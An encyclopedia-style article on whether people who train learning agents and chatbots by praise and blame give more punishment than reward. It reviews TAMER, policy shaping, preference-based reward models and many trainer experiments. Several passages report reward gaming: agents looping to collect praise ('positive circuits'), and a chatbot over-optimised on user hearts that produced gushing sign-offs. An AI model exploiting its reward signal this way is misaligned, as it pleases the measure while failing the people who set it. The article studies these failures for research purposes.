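# Negativity bias in human trainers of artificial agents

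## Training machines by reward and punishment

Negativity bias in human trainers of artificial agents is a tendency to give feedback on a machine's wrong actions more readily than on its right ones. People can train a program or a robot by watching it act and telling it "good" or "bad", and some of them point out every fault but say nothing when it behaves well. How common this is remains unclear. In most laboratory studies of people training game characters and robots, the trainers gave more praise than blame, while the feedback people give chatbots during conversations is mostly negative. Many learning algorithms turn each piece of feedback into a number and adjust the machine to get the highest total, so too much praise or too much blame can teach it something the trainer did not intend.

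### Agents, policies and returns

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions and can change its behaviour through training. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical treatment of how a policy improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, and the algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward.

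In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Suppose a programmer trains the dog instead, subtracting 1 point for every step and 5 more for every green square, and adding 10 for reaching the yellow square. One run from start to target is an episode, and the sum of its points is the return. A dog that walks straight through two green squares and arrives in four steps has a return of 10 − 4 − 10 = −4. A six-step route around the green squares has a return of 4, and an eight-step detour has a return of 2. The six-step route has the highest return of the three, although the programmer never described it.

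Some tasks have no natural end, and an endless sum can grow without limit. Algorithms therefore usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the 10 points for arriving count for 5.9 if they come on the sixth step and 4.8 if they come on the eighth. With γ = 0, only the next number counts.

To choose between actions, many algorithms estimate each action's value, which is the return expected from taking it and then following the policy. An action's value can differ greatly from its immediate reward. On the six-step route, each of the first five steps earns a reward of −1 even though all five are correct, and no human trainer would scold the dog for them.

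### How marks become lessons

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of what the agent did, as opposed to a demonstration of the task or an instruction about what to do next. It is attractive because it requires little of the trainer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. In the virtual dog study, people gave feedback after every step by moving a slider that ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock on one side to praise and treats on the other, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

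From here on, "reward" and "punishment" mean the trainer's positive and negative marks, before anyone assigns them numbers. "Numerical reward" means the quantity inside the algorithm, and "silence" means that the trainer gave no mark.

The most direct design uses the trainer's feedback as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system that counted a reward as +0.5, a punishment as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer was not. But even consistent feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. If a trainer says "good" whenever a dog steps towards a target and says nothing when it steps away, a dog that keeps going back and forth keeps collecting rewards, while one that reaches the target gets no more. Such a loop is called a positive circuit. It arises because the trainer means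 "good" only as a comment on what the dog just did, but the algorithm treats it as a reward to accumulate. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, earlier researchers often ran into positive circuits when they treated human feedback as something to maximise.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that does not add up expected future rewards. It relies on the observation that a trainer who rewards or punishes an action can already take into account where the action leads. The feedback is then a label on the action, and the agent only has to learn to predict the labels. At each step, the agent predicts the feedback the trainer would give to every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. When feedback arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction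 and corrects its model of the trainer by a fraction of the error. In fast tasks, it spreads the feedback over the last few actions, since people need at least a fifth of a second to react. When no feedback arrives, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped training, satisfied with the result.

A TAMER agent ignores future feedback, so it has no incentive to step back just to earn praise for stepping forward again. It also learns quickly. When nine people trained agents to play Tetris, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average by the third game. The other methods that Knox and Stone tabulated cleared five or fewer by then, though the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

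In this design, punishment makes the agent explore. If an agent has settled on a wrong action, the trainer punishes that action until its predicted mark falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found that their agents explored enough this way without any random moves. An agent whose trainer hardly ever punished it would explore much less.

One can also treat marks as evidence about which action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, objected that converting "yes, that's right" into +1 is arbitrary, and worked with probabilities. Let C be the chance that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in some state. The probability that the action is a good one is then

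C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If the trainer is correct 80% of the time, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is correct, and two give 0.94. Further praise only moves the probability closer to 1, so the agent cannot keep accumulating points from it. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, this method learned faster than methods that converted labels into numbers, at least when labels were frequent and always correct. However, those tests used a simulated teacher, and the formula does not treat a lack of feedback as evidence.

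MacGlashan and colleagues preferred to interpret a mark as a measure of advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of continuing with the current policy. For a dog that usually takes the eight-step detour, the step that opens the six-step route has an advantage of 4 − 2 = 2. Once the dog takes the shorter route every time, the same step has an advantage of 0. A numerical reward in a standard problem does not shrink like this as the agent improves. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for adjusting rewards during training, treats the two as mathematically distinct.

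Chatbots receive most of their feedback on whole answers. In the usual procedure a person sees two answers to one question and picks the better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that such comparisons have become so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a name for them alone. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones come out higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to raise its score. In the standard formula the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

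e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Only the difference between them counts, and adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Each comparison also has exactly one winner and one loser. A person who compares answers therefore cannot hand out more blame than praise, however critical their temperament.

The imbalance returns when users can rate a single answer with a thumb or a heart, because they can also choose not to respond. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model for Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to messages. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, and raised the share of hearts in the training data to a tenth so that the model had enough to learn from. A 0 can therefore mean that the user disliked the answer or that the user was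 content and moved on. When they gave predicted hearts substantial weight in training the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, users gave the new version 28% more hearts. Pushing the training too far also produced sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!".

### Why the balance of marks matters

Two trainers of the virtual dog can agree completely that the right steps are those that keep off the green, yet create different incentives solely because they respond to different steps. Suppose one rewards every right step and ignores wrong ones, while the other punishes every wrong step and ignores right ones. If a reward counts as +1, a punishment as −1 and no response as 0, without discounting, the rewarding trainer's dog earns 6 for the six-step route and 8 for the detour. It can earn even more by wandering around off the green and never arriving. The punishing trainer's dog earns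 0 for either safe route, and also 0 for staying where it is.

Standard reinforcement learning does not represent that difference. The agent receives a numerical reward at every step, and 0 is just a number between −1 and 1. When a person gives the feedback, silence can also be informative, and its meaning depends on the person. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built this into their model of the trainer in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. Suppose a trainer rewards 90% of right actions, punishes only 10% of wrong ones, and never misjudges an action. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, an action that meets with silence has a 10% chance of being right. For a trainer who rewards 10% of right actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, the chance is 90%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of trainer will misinterpret every silence, which Loftin and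 colleagues warn can severely degrade learning.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, instructions alone changed what trainers meant by silence, which suggests that the habit is not a fixed trait. The researchers told trainers either that the agent would take silence as positive or that it would take it as negative. The agent learned well only if its interpretation matched the trainer's.

Trainers may also be more negative when they choose when to give feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop beside a robot and judged with a thumb up or down whether it kept enough distance from others. For 21 of them, a question popped up after every third crate the robot carried away, and on average 93% of their marks were positive. The other 23 opened the panel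 whenever they liked. They gave fewer marks, which were still mostly positive (78%). The robot did not learn during the session, so the gap cannot be explained by its improving. However, the groups were small, and the prompt tended to appear just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have made people rate it more favorably. The self-timed marks agreed better with how safe people later said they had felt, so the extra thumbs down were probably more than noise.

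*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot in public use, records very different ratios of positive to negative marks for different activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model trained on those marks could score well by recognising the activity, regardless of the answer. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. The developers decided against optimising the marks directly.

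### Three meanings of negativity bias

Psychologists mostly use "negativity bias" to mean that bad information affects people more strongly than good information. In-Mind's *Negativity Bias* gives the example that losing $10 feels worse than gaining $10 feels good, though the effect can disappear when bad things are as common as good ones. The bias describes how strongly people react, which doesn't determine what feedback they will give a machine. For example, someone may be more annoyed by a robot's one mistake than pleased by its nine successes, but still give it a thumbs-up for each success.

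The phrase "negativity bias" can also describe a learner, human or artificial, that changes its expectations more after bad outcomes than after good ones. For example, a program might raise its estimate of an action's value by a tenth of the difference when a result is better than expected, but lower it by three tenths of the difference when a result is worse. After equal numbers of both, with differences all of the same size, its estimate will be too low. This bias comes from how the program updates its estimates, so it would occur even if the trainer's rewards and punishments were perfectly fair.

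Negativity bias in a trainer is a greater readiness to punish a wrong action than to reward a right one. Counting punishments and rewards is not enough to detect it. If a dog goes wrong four times in five, an unbiased trainer who responds to every step may punish forty times and reward ten over fifty steps.

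## What it means to punish more than reward

Calling a trainer negative can mean any of four things. The trainer may give more punishments than rewards, give stronger punishments than rewards, or set such a high standard that few actions avoid punishment. The trainer may also respond to a larger share of the agent's errors than of its successes, which is the sense of negativity bias used here. A trainer can be negative by one of these measures and positive by another.

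### Counting the marks

The number of marks is the easiest thing to measure, because it requires only a log of what the trainer did. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses the term "reward positivity" for the ratio of a trainer's positive marks to negative ones. Counting marks made sense in that paper because it studied positive circuits. To draw conclusions about the trainer from the count, though, we also need to know how often the agent was right.

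Let p be the fraction of the agent's actions that are correct. Let a be the reward rate, the chance that the trainer rewards an action they consider correct, and b the punishment rate, the chance that they punish one they consider wrong. Suppose for now that the trainer never misjudges an action. Out of N actions, pN are correct and earn paN rewards on average, while (1 − p)N are wrong and earn (1 − p)bN punishments. The share of marks that are punishments is therefore

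(1 − p)b / [(1 − p)b + pa].

For 100 actions, this gives:

| Trainer | Correct actions | Rewards | Punishments | Punishments as share of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed (a = 0.8, b = 0.8) | 30 | 24 | 56 | 70% |
| Even-handed (a = 0.8, b = 0.8) | 90 | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Readier to punish (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) | 90 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Readier to reward (a = 0.9, b = 0.5) | 30 | 27 | 35 | 56% |

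A trainer who is equally ready to punish errors and reward correct actions gives mostly punishments while the agent is bad at the task and mostly rewards once it has improved. A trainer who is nine times as ready to punish errors as to reward correct actions gives equal numbers of both when the agent is right 90% of the time. A trainer who prefers to reward can still give mostly punishments if the agent is usually wrong.

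Dividing punishments by rewards separates the trainer's contribution from the agent's:

punishments / rewards = (b / a) × (1 − p) / p.

If the agent is right nine times in ten, the last factor is 1/9, and punishments outnumber rewards only when b is more than nine times a. A trainer with a strong negativity bias can therefore still give mostly rewards, while mostly punishments can come from an unbiased trainer whose agent is usually wrong. Raw counts cannot establish a bias in either direction without knowing the agent's error rate.

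Trainers' mistakes distort the count further. Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteers training a virtual dog gave the wrong kind of mark about 8.5% of the time, and that paid online workers did so about 3.4% of the time. If an even-handed trainer misjudges 8.5% of actions and the agent is right 90% of the time, punishments make up 17% of the marks instead of 10%, because most of the misjudged actions are correct ones.

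### Strength and standards

Counting rewards and punishments also ignores how strong each one is. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train a Tetris agent with one key for positive feedback and another for negative. Each further press made the feedback stronger, so a single placement could receive anything from −4 to +4. Suppose a trainer taps the positive key once for each of ten good placements and the negative key four times for each of three bad ones. Rewards outnumber punishments by ten to three, but the total is 10 − 12 = −2. A trainer who praises a robot in a normal voice and shouts when it makes a mistake creates the same mismatch.

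The strength of feedback is the measure closest to what psychologists call negativity bias, but it is ambiguous. Loftin and colleagues note that a strong punishment could reflect how bad the action was, how sure the trainer is that it was wrong, or general frustration with the agent. In their experiments, they allowed only one level of reward and one of punishment, and their algorithms used only the last feedback for each action, so trainers could correct a wrong button press.

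A trainer with stricter standards punishes more often, even if a and b stay the same. Suppose 60% of an agent's actions are the best available, 30% are clumsy but acceptable, and 10% are plainly wrong. For a lenient trainer who objects only to the plainly wrong actions, p = 0.9. For a strict trainer who also objects to the clumsy ones, p = 0.6. If both respond to 80% of the actions they approve of and 80% of those they object to, punishments make up 10% of the lenient trainer's marks and 40% of the strict trainer's. The strict trainer still has no negativity bias in the sense used here. Standards can also change during a session. MacGlashan and colleagues describe trainers who reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later.

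When people give scores, the standard is the zero point, the score at which feedback turns from negative to positive. Trainers rarely state it, so the programmer has to pick one. Metz and colleagues distinguish the measurement an interface records, such as a click on "4", from the reward signal the programmer translates it into. A reward can therefore be negative solely because of how the programmer translated the score.

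Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, found that this choice affects what a robot learns. They showed 90 online workers short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers called each action good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's marks, and converted the scores in several ways:

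- A fixed cut counted anything above 5 as positive and the rest as negative.
- A moving cut compared each score with the average over a window of 20. A score equal to the average counted as negative, so a worker who gave nothing but 10s would have given nothing but punishments.
- A method called STEADY sorted each person's scores into a high group and a low group, and adjusted the weight of each score according to where it lay in its group.

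The return on this task could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY earned about 5 points more on average than those trained with the fixed cut, and about 6 more than those trained with the moving cut, although all learned from the same scores. Some of that advantage may come from the weights rather than the zero point.

The workers did not apply their own standards consistently either. The researchers did not mention that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. Only 25% of the scores were identical the second time, though 78% were within two points, and more than half of the workers became more generous. With a fixed cutoff between 5 and 6, raising a score from 5 to 6 turns a punishment into a reward, even though the robot did the same thing.

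### Whether a 4 is a punishment

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a hard case. Thirty-six people scored a robot playing the card game Set. Each card has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), and three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board had 12 cards, and only one of the 220 possible choices of three was a set. Participants first looked for the set themselves for up to a minute, and then saw the answer. The robot then pointed to three cards at a time until it found the set, and participants had to score each attempt from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent).

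The researchers had scripted all of the robot's choices. Over eight boards it made 34 attempts, of which 8 were right and 26 were wrong. The right ones received an average score of 9.87 and the wrong ones 4.20. The average for all attempts was 5.53, almost exactly the middle of the scale, but this mostly reflects how often the script made the robot wrong, so it is weak evidence that the trainers balanced praise and blame. If the same people had given the same scores to a robot that was right nine times in ten, the average would have been 9.3.

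If the zero point is 5.5, the middle of the scale, the average score for a success is 4.4 points above it and the average score for a failure is 1.3 points below, so praise is more than three times as strong as blame. But if every score for a failure counts as a punishment, 76% of the scores are punishments. If the zero point is 1, the lowest score available, no score is a punishment. The rate of response cannot reveal a bias, because participants had to score every attempt, which makes a and b both equal to 1.

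There is good reason to read a 4 as partial credit. Every participant gave different scores to different failures, which they would not have done if they only wanted to mark the robot wrong. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores, using the number of cards that belonged to the set and the number of features that satisfied the rule. On average, the formula accounted for 84% of the variation in scores. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both. On one board, each successive wrong attempt contained more of the right cards but satisfied fewer of the feature rules, so someone who cared about cards would have raised the score each time, while someone who cared about features would have lowered it.

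Still, the same pattern would appear if a 1 were a severe punishment and a 4 a mild one. The scores show how people ranked the failures, but not at which score they stopped disapproving.

The ranking alone had large effects on a simulated learner. The researchers used each person's formula to score robot choices on 10 million smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network to predict each set of scores. They tested every network on 1,000 new boards by taking the choice with the highest predicted score. The networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average. The best network always found it, and the worst found it 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for guessing. Participants who knew more about machine learning were not significantly better teachers. The scores used for training were extrapolated from 34 scores per person, so the range of results might be different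 if people scored the boards themselves.

Harshness by itself should not matter to these networks, since subtracting 5 from every label would not change which choice scores highest. It matters more to a TAMER agent, which relies on punishment to explore. Yu and colleagues subtracted 5 from the raw scores they gave to TAMER because it performs poorly when no scores are negative. If an agent predicts 0 for actions it has never tried, a raw score of 4 makes it repeat its last action, while the adjusted score of −1 makes it try a different one. Whether a 4 works as a punishment for that agent therefore depends on the programmer as well as the trainer.

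### What a sound test needs

To estimate a and b, a researcher has to know which actions were wrong, leave trainers free to stay silent, and record the marks for each action separately.

Loftin and colleagues used a very simple task that met all three conditions. A rat approached from one edge of the screen, and the dog was supposed to run towards that edge, so there was one right answer each time. Trainers could reward, punish or do nothing. The shares of correct and wrong moves that received a mark give estimates of a and b, respectively. Trainers' mistakes bring the two estimates closer together. With an error rate of 8.5%, a trainer whose true rates are 0.1 and 0.9 would appear to have rates of about 0.17 and 0.83, which understates the bias.

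In richer tasks it is harder to say what counts as an error. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) compared 26 people with a simulated teacher that accepted only one way of winning at Pac-Man and marked other winning moves as bad. The people accepted several ways of winning, and their marks were more useful. On one board, agents that used them averaged 413 points, compared with 372 for agents that used the simulated teacher's marks. A researcher who treated the simulated teacher's marks as correct would wrongly conclude that people had praised errors, when they had recognised other good moves.

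A task's numerical reward can be just as misleading as an answer key. In *CHARM* (2025), Fang, Yu and colleagues asked 46 people in a university atrium to rate simulated robots assembling nuts or preparing coffee. On average, people's ratings agreed with the reward about whether the behaviour was positive, neutral or negative only 52% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be human error, but some may arise because people care about things the reward omits. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight human raters, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour with similar returns.

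Trainers need to be able to stay silent, since a trainer who must mark everything cannot show a difference between a and b. Researchers also should not tell trainers what silence means. Cederborg and colleagues first let people mark Pac-Man's moves without any such instruction, and they were silent 30% of the time. When the researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, the average score of agents using their marks fell from 413 to 371 on the same board.

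The overall amount of silence does not reveal a bias either. If Pac-Man is right 90% of the time, a trainer with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, who is biased toward reward, is silent on 30% of moves. So is a trainer with a = 0.67 and b = 0.97, who is biased toward punishment. Changes in the amount of silence are only slightly more informative. Knox and colleagues programmed a Tetris agent to choose worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent, and found that this made trainers give more feedback overall. Trainers with a negativity bias would respond this way, but so would trainers who paid more attention to an agent that seemed to need help.

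Ratings of long stretches of behaviour are also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues asked for one rating after every 30 actions. If each action has an independent 90% chance of being correct, only about 4% of such stretches contain no errors. A trainer who gives a bad rating whenever they notice an error would rate almost every stretch as bad, while one who rates average quality would rate almost every stretch as good. Neither set of ratings would show how readily the trainer responds to a single right or wrong action.

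Even with a good design, a successful agent may make too few errors for researchers to measure b. If it makes only five, a trainer with b = 0.8 has a 33% chance of punishing all five and so appearing to punish every error. Recorded or scripted behaviour avoids this, because researchers can include enough errors and show every trainer the same ones. But the agent then does not respond to the marks, so trainers never see their feedback change its behaviour.

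## What trainers did in experiments with learning agents

In most experiments on how people train agents, the trainers gave more rewards than punishments. Whether that shows a preference for praise depends on how often the agent was right. An even-handed trainer's share of rewards matches the agent's share of right actions, so 70% praise is generous if the agent was right half the time, and harsh if it was right nine times in ten. The researchers seldom reported the agent's error rate, but some of their tasks allow a rough estimate.

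### Sophie's Kitchen

The early evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006). In the experiment, 18 people played Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs into a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, transferring the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Players could communicate with the robot only by dragging the mouse, up for a green (positive) bar or down for a red (negative) one, and the length of the bar set a value between −1 and 1. The robot used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.75, and at first it moved around the kitchen more or less at random. Players could train it for as long as they liked, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake it could then make by itself. All but one succeeded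 in teaching it.

On average, 69.8% of a player's messages were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that this was because the robot improved, so they looked at the first quarter of each session, when it was still doing badly. Even then, most players had given more rewards than punishments (16 of the 18, according to a later paper by Knox and Stone). This is better evidence of a preference for reward than the overall figure is, because by the end of a successful session the robot may well have been right more than 70% of the time.

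However, players used some of the green bars as hints about what to do next rather than as praise. Players could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. Although the instructions described all messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had done nothing with it yet, so the player must have meant "use this next". Many players tried messages about objects early on and gave them up when they seemed to have no special effect. If the counts include these hints, they overstate how much praise players gave, especially in the first quarter.

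Thomaz and colleagues suggested two explanations for the surplus of reward. Players may have wanted to encourage the robot or felt bad about punishing it, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have concluded that punishment did not work, because it lowered an estimate in the algorithm but produced no visible reaction, so the robot could seem to be ignoring them.

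These explanations lead to different predictions. If players used the green bar to encourage the agent, they should use a separate encouragement button for the extra praise, leaving the rest of their feedback more balanced. If they stopped punishing because nothing happened, a visible reaction should make them punish more. Thomaz and colleagues planned to test the second prediction with an "undo" response, in which a punished robot would, for example, put down an object it had just picked up. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), they worked with a physical robot as well as the game, and treated negative feedback as both a comment on the past action and a message about what to do next. Other researchers' experiments provide evidence on both explanations.

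### Praise with nobody to encourage

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), re-examined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Twenty-seven had taught an agent to play Tetris, and 19 had taught one to solve "mountain car", in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Neither agent had a face or a name. Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative values each trainer gave, so the totals reflect both the number and strength of the marks. The positive total was larger for 45 of the trainers, and the two totals were equal for the other.

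An agent that learns quickly is soon right most of the time, so most of these trainers could have given more reward than punishment without being biased. Eight Tetris trainers are more telling, because they also gave more reward than punishment even though their agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and many averaged less than one. But the frequent reward may be part of why the agents played so badly, since a TAMER agent relies on punishment to make it try something else. These trainers may also have been poor judges of Tetris who rewarded moves they thought were good.

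Knox and colleagues tested whether people behave differently when they know they are teaching. They told the 27 students who trained the Tetris agent that it would learn from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. The agent actually learned from both groups. Positive feedback outweighed negative feedback in both. Nobody can motivate a player in a recording, so a deliberate attempt to encourage the agent cannot fully explain this imbalance. It could still explain part of it, because Knox and colleagues reported only that the imbalance existed in each group and did not compare its size. People may also be polite out of habit, even when it serves no purpose.

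Some members of the team had expected the teaching group to give much less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, which is close to the idea that people do not reward routine work. The researchers compared the groups over nine stretches of 80 moves each and found no significant difference in how often people responded, whether they believed they were teaching or critiquing a recording. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one.

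The instructions may have encouraged praise, because they told students to press one key if the agent had made a good move and the other if it had made a bad one. A student who followed them literally would reward every good move. In their next experiment, Knox and colleagues told students to press a key only if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the agent. People responded less often, as intended, but positive feedback still outweighed negative feedback in all three groups, including two in which the agent sometimes chose moves it predicted the trainer would like less.

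Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar count with the mountain car. Ten university students with no experience of machine learning had half a second after each of the car's moves to agree, disagree or do nothing. On average, 66% of their marks were positive, and individual shares ranged from 57% to 100%. The researchers took this as confirmation that people are more likely to respond to actions they see as correct.

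That conclusion depends on how many of the car's moves looked correct to the students. The car can accelerate in the direction it is travelling (usually the best choice), accelerate the other way, or coast. Suppose it chose at random, as an untrained agent roughly does. If students approved only of the best choice, a third of the moves were right, and students were about four times as likely to reward a right move as to punish a wrong one. If they also found coasting acceptable, two thirds of the moves were right, and an even-handed trainer would have given 66% praise. The students also gave very few marks, probably about six each, and some of these probably reached the car after it had made its next move. This experiment is therefore weak evidence for a preference in either direction.

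### When the agent reacts to "no"

An experiment with spoken feedback comes close to testing whether people punish more when the agent reacts. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, asked 14 people to teach a simulated robot to pick up a nut and deliver it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The trainers could say only "yes" and "no". They believed a program was listening, but another participant was secretly steering the robot. This operator could hear the trainer but saw only an empty grid, and had to work out where to steer from the trainer's voice. When the operator did nothing, the robot moved at random.

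The operator could turn the robot around as soon as the trainer said "no", so punishment was much less likely to seem futile than in Sophie's Kitchen. Trainers still said "yes" more often than "no" overall. Individually, five of the 14 said "yes" significantly more often, and the other nine showed no significant imbalance. This suggests that people can favour praise even when punishment works, but an operator who responds well to "no" also makes fewer mistakes, which would lead even an even-handed trainer to say "yes" more often. Separate response rates for moves towards the target and moves away from it would make the result more informative.

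Although the trainers said "yes" more often than "no", 13 of the 14 said "no" significantly more loudly and with more energy, and seven used a significantly different pitch for the two words. An algorithm that weighted each word by its volume would therefore treat the feedback as more negative than one that only counted the words.

At least two features of the experiment call for caution about this finding. The researchers averaged loudness over the whole word, and "yes" ends in a quiet hiss while "no" is voiced throughout, so some of the difference may come from the words themselves. To get more expressive speech, they also told trainers that the agent would pay attention to how they spoke, and asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old. These instructions may have exaggerated both the warmth of a "yes" and the alarm in a "no", and it is hard to know how people would talk to a household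 robot without them.

### Whether a cute robot gets more praise

People might also be lenient with an agent because it looks like a pet or a child. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested this in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* with a robot arm that had to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. A tablet attached to the robot showed one of two faces, one with large eyes low on the face, like a baby's, and the other with small eyes higher up. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot with each face, and could press "p" for positive or "n" for negative as often as they liked.

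Participants rated the face with large eyes as cuter than the plainer one (4.0 versus 2.8 out of 5). On average, they gave the cute robot 2.65 positive marks for every negative one, and the plainer robot 1.71. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061, one-sided test), so Eggers and colleagues present it as a possible trend that needs a larger study.

The experiment usefully controlled how well the robot did by showing everyone two recordings of successes and two of failures for each face. If half of what they saw had deserved praise, the ratios would mean that people were 2.65 times as ready to reward the cute robot as to punish it, and 1.71 times as ready with the plainer one. But a failed attempt can include many good movements, such as a clean grasp before the robot drops the toy in the wrong place, so an even-handed trainer who gave feedback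 on individual movements could have given more rewards than punishments.

Averaging ratios also makes the trainers look more positive. If one person gives four rewards for every punishment and another gives four punishments for every reward, their reward-to-punishment ratios average about 2.1, even though together they are balanced. The ratios in this experiment varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 2.26 for the cute robot and 1.23 for the plainer one. The preference for praise may therefore have been small, particularly with the plainer robot.

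Participants' comments suggest that they sympathized with the robots. Many encouraged both robots or made remarks to the effect that the robot was trying its best, even though they were watching recordings. Such sympathy could increase praise for robots with faces, but it is a less natural explanation for the praise people gave Tetris agents and a simulated car.

Eggers and colleagues also repeat the finding about the Tetris trainers who kept praising terrible play, and put their share at 17%. These eight trainers were 17% of all 46 people Knox and Stone counted, but 30% of the 27 who trained Tetris agents.

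### Trainers who punished more

The clearest exception to the general pattern is another experiment in Knox and Stone's 2012 paper. They recruited 42 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a simulated robot to navigate a small maze. The shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Trainers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it, and the session ended when the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. Each trainer got a robot with one of five discount factors, from 0 (only the next reward or punishment counts) to 1 (all future ones count equally).

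Of the 42 trainers, 28 gave more reward than punishment. The other 14 did not, compared with just one of the 46 in the earlier records. Most of those 14 had robots with high discount factors. Knox and Stone assigned the robots at random, so it is unlikely that harsher people just happened to get these ones. Something about how those robots behaved led their trainers to punish more.

One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." A robot that adds up future rewards can settle into a loop of actions that earns net positive reward, and more praise will not get it out. Thomaz and colleagues suspected the reverse in Sophie's Kitchen, where players may have stopped punishing because nothing happened when they did. People may use whichever key seems to have an effect.

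Knox and Stone found further support for this in their 2014 article. They repeated the maze experiment with one change to how the robot learned. Reaching the goal no longer ended the episode. Instead, the robot continued from the start, so rewards on the next trip also counted towards the value of reaching the goal. This gave the robot less reason to avoid the goal, and the relationship between the discount factor and the balance of marks disappeared. That would be surprising if the surplus of punishment reflected a fixed trait of the trainers.

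The length of the route gives an estimate of how often the robots took a right step, meaning one that brought them closer to the goal. A robot that starts 19 steps away and never arrives can have taken at most 18 more steps towards the goal than away from it. Over 300 steps, that means at most 159 right steps, or 53%. If more than 53% of the feedback from such a robot's trainer was reward, the trainer was readier to reward than to punish. In each group, the robots that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers had the highest ratios of reward to punishment, so some of the most positive trainers probably did prefer to reward.

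The same reasoning suggests that a few of the others may have had a negativity bias. A robot that reached the goal five times without bumping into walls must have taken the right step at least 66% of the time. If its trainer gave equal amounts of reward and punishment, they were nearly twice as ready to punish a wrong step as to reward a right one. Knox and Stone report that, among robots with high discount factors, the best performers received the most negative feedback. But a robot that often bumped into walls could have reached the goal five times with a much lower share of right steps. Trainers also knew that pressing a key more often made the feedback stronger, so a surplus of punishment may partly reflect stronger reactions to the same number of errors.

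In a study by MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers' feedback to a virtual dog was also negative on average when the dog kept repeating a mediocre performance instead of improving.

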